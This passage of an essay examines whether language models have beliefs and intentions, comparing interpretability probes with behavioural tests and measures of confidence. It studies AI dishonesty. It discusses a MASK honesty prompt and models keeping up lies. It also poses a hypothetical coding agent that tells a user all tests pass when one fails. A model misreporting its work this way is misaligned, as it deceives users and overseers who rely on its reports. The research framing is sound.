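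Friedman and Duede discuss desire using Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's list of the tendencies of a system that desires something, which include acting to bring it about and noticing relevant information. Researchers could look for these tendencies in activations, but Friedman and Duede suspect that offering the model choices would reveal at least as much.

On intention, Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams on a model writing a rhyming couplet. The model had settled on "hat" as the last word, but "cat" also influenced how it wrote the line. Williams took this as evidence against a real intention, since an intention commits the planner to one option. Friedman and Duede reply that people often pursue one plan in a way that keeps a second available. The internal finding fits both readings, and they think only the model's behaviour in a wider range of situations could help decide between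 them.

These cases show that a single internal reading is ambiguous, but they don't show that all internal evidence must be. Researchers could, for instance, record a probe's score while varying the evidence and the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede leave this possibility open, since they call the methods inadequate "at least currently, if not necessarily".

Cappelen and Dever make a more fundamental objection by imagining a module that constrains what a brain does without taking part in its neural circuits, so that recording neurons would never reveal it. The example doesn't carry over well to language models, because a model's input, weights and activations fully determine its next-token probabilities. Something outside the model, such as an agent's memory file, could play a similar role, but researchers can read that too.

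As an alternative, Friedman and Duede propose treating the conversation as the model's environment. Researchers would vary the model's training, instructions, prompts, tools and access to earlier text, and observe what it writes and does. Friedman and Duede favour severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. In one example of a behavioural experiment, Geng and colleagues asked models whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about such topics, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Developers can learn from this that a long conversation may change a model's conduct, whether or not it has beliefs. But the shift could be a change in belief, acceptance or role, so the experiment has the same ambiguity that Friedman and Duede find in probes.

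Their best example supports combining behavioural and internal evidence. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Scientists had studied their nervous systems using signals that covered the whole fish, but watching the fish hunt suggested that these signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced narrower ones. When the scientists applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

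### Lies, roles and mistakes

The strongest argument for probing is that the same false sentence can be a lie, part of a role or an honest mistake, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. But Smith and colleagues find it hard to establish what a model believes, even with a definition of belief like Dennett's.

We usually infer beliefs from actions by assuming something about desires. A dog that runs to the kitchen probably believes there is food there, because we know that dogs want food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. A model that only produces text also has no actions to compare with its words, so if it contradicts itself, it isn't clear which statement to trust. A model's beliefs also seem to depend far more on context than an animal's do.

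In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security incident and has to answer the president's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its ramrod-straight posture and then assured him that everything was secure. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as a fiction exercise. When told to stop role-playing after MASK prompts, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

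When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. The researchers conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

In both cases, researchers learned more by observing more behaviour, so behaviour can sometimes separate belief from role-play without a probe. Behaviour is least helpful when a model keeps up a lie, because it will also lie in reply to follow-up questions. Researchers then have to infer its belief from other contexts, where it may believe something else. A probe might help here, but testing it on sustained lies involves the circularity that Cooney and colleagues describe.

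### Three measures of confidence

Behaviour doesn't provide an obvious measure of how strongly a model believes something. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street describe three common methods in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, ask it a hundred times who directed the film and count how often it names Fincher, or give it the claim and read the probability it assigns to "True".

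Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally intend these measurements as literal claims about a model's confidence. Many want honest models that report their own confidence, and they recognise that a model could give well-calibrated probabilities just by imitating a well-calibrated person. If they cared only about useful numbers, the imitation would be good enough. Keeling and Street doubt that the methods measure what researchers intend, so even if models have degrees of belief, the figures researchers report may be generally wrong.

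Counting answers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.60, "Tarantino" 0.25 and "Coppola" 0.15. Programs often adjust such probabilities before choosing an answer, using a setting called the temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model names Fincher about 60 times in 100. At T = 0.5, the proportion is

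0.60² / (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.36 / 0.445 ≈ 0.81.

The measured confidence rises from 60% to 81%, though nothing in the model has changed. An interpretivist would want a number that also predicts the model's bets and decisions, and Smolin and Wilder took this approach.

### When a model denies what the probe scores as true

Suppose a coding agent runs its tests and one of them fails. A probe gives "One of the tests fails" a score of 0.93, but the agent tells the user that all the tests pass. Researchers should first look at the probabilities the agent gave to both replies, to check whether it is just biased towards positive answers. If it isn't, researchers will focus on different things depending on which of the three main approaches to belief they take.

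A functionalist would consider the internal state a good candidate for a belief if it responds to the test results and guides the agent's later work. In that case, the message to the user may be a lie. A judgment theorist would give the message little weight, since people can assert what they don't judge to be true. But the high score might show only that the agent has understood what the log says. An interpretivist would look for the beliefs and desires that best explain everything the agent does, including sending the message.

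Researchers could separate these possibilities by telling the agent to release the code if all the tests pass and repair it otherwise. They would also tell it that nobody will read its messages. They could then repeat the run while shifting the activation along the probe's direction towards "false". The table shows what each theorist could reasonably conclude about whether the agent believes that a test fails.

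| What the agent does | Functionalist | Judgment theorist | Interpretivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code, but releases it after the shift | The agent has the belief, and the probe probably reads it | The agent probably made the judgment | The agent has the belief and probably lied |
| Repairs the code with or without the shift | The agent probably has the belief, but in a state the probe doesn't read | The agent probably made the judgment, but the probe may not detect it | The agent has the belief and probably lied |
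| Releases the code with or without the shift | The state isn't working as a belief | The agent may only have grasped the thought | The agent believes that all the tests pass |

The last row contains a real disagreement. The interpretivist attributes the opposite belief because it fits both the message and the release. A functionalist needn't, because the agent might have released the code out of habit, without any state that represents the tests as passing. Telling the agent to release the code only if a test fails would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that believed all the tests had passed would then hold the code back, while one acting out of habit would still release it.

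The judgment theorist needs a different control, such as putting the same log in a story about a fictional programmer and scoring the claim again. If the claim still scored 0.93, the probe would be responding to what the text presents as true, so the original score would be poor evidence of a judgment.

### When a model asserts what the probe scores as false

If a probe is coherent, it gives a claim's negation a high score when it gives the claim a low one. A model that asserts a low-scoring claim is therefore again denying something that the probe scores as true. But a low score can also mean that the model has no information about the claim, as with invented cities.

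In an example from Lederman and Mahowald, a model asked about Lu might say without any evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard. They point out that attributing this belief to the model could still be useful, because it predicts that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge. Suppose a probe had given "Lu teaches at Harvard" a score of 0.10 just before the model made the claim.

An interpretivist could say that the model believes the claim if its later answers fit. A judgment theorist who follows Sosa would compare the model to the quiz contestant who guesses, and deny that it judged anything when it wrote the sentence. A functionalist would want another probe reading, because the sentence is now part of the model's input and may have created a new state. If the score rose to 0.85 and shifting it back made the model stop placing the office in Cambridge, the new state would have some of the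 functions of a belief.

The state might still be acceptance rather than belief. Researchers could give the model a search tool and ask it to post Lu either a flyer or an original passport. If it sends the flyer straight to Harvard but looks up the address before sending the passport, it may only have accepted the claim as good enough for a minor task. The test isn't conclusive, because a person who is fairly confident of an address might also check it before posting a passport. If the model reported the same confidence in both cases and only its willingness to act changed, either explanation would fit. If its reported confidence also fell for the passport, without new evidence about Lu, acceptance would be more likely.

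Researchers could also ask the model about Lu in a hundred new conversations. If it named Harvard in only three of them, it would have no stable belief about where Lu teaches. An interpretivist could still attribute the belief that Lu teaches there to those three conversations, as Chalmers does with quasi-beliefs. A functionalist who requires beliefs to last would not count this as a belief.
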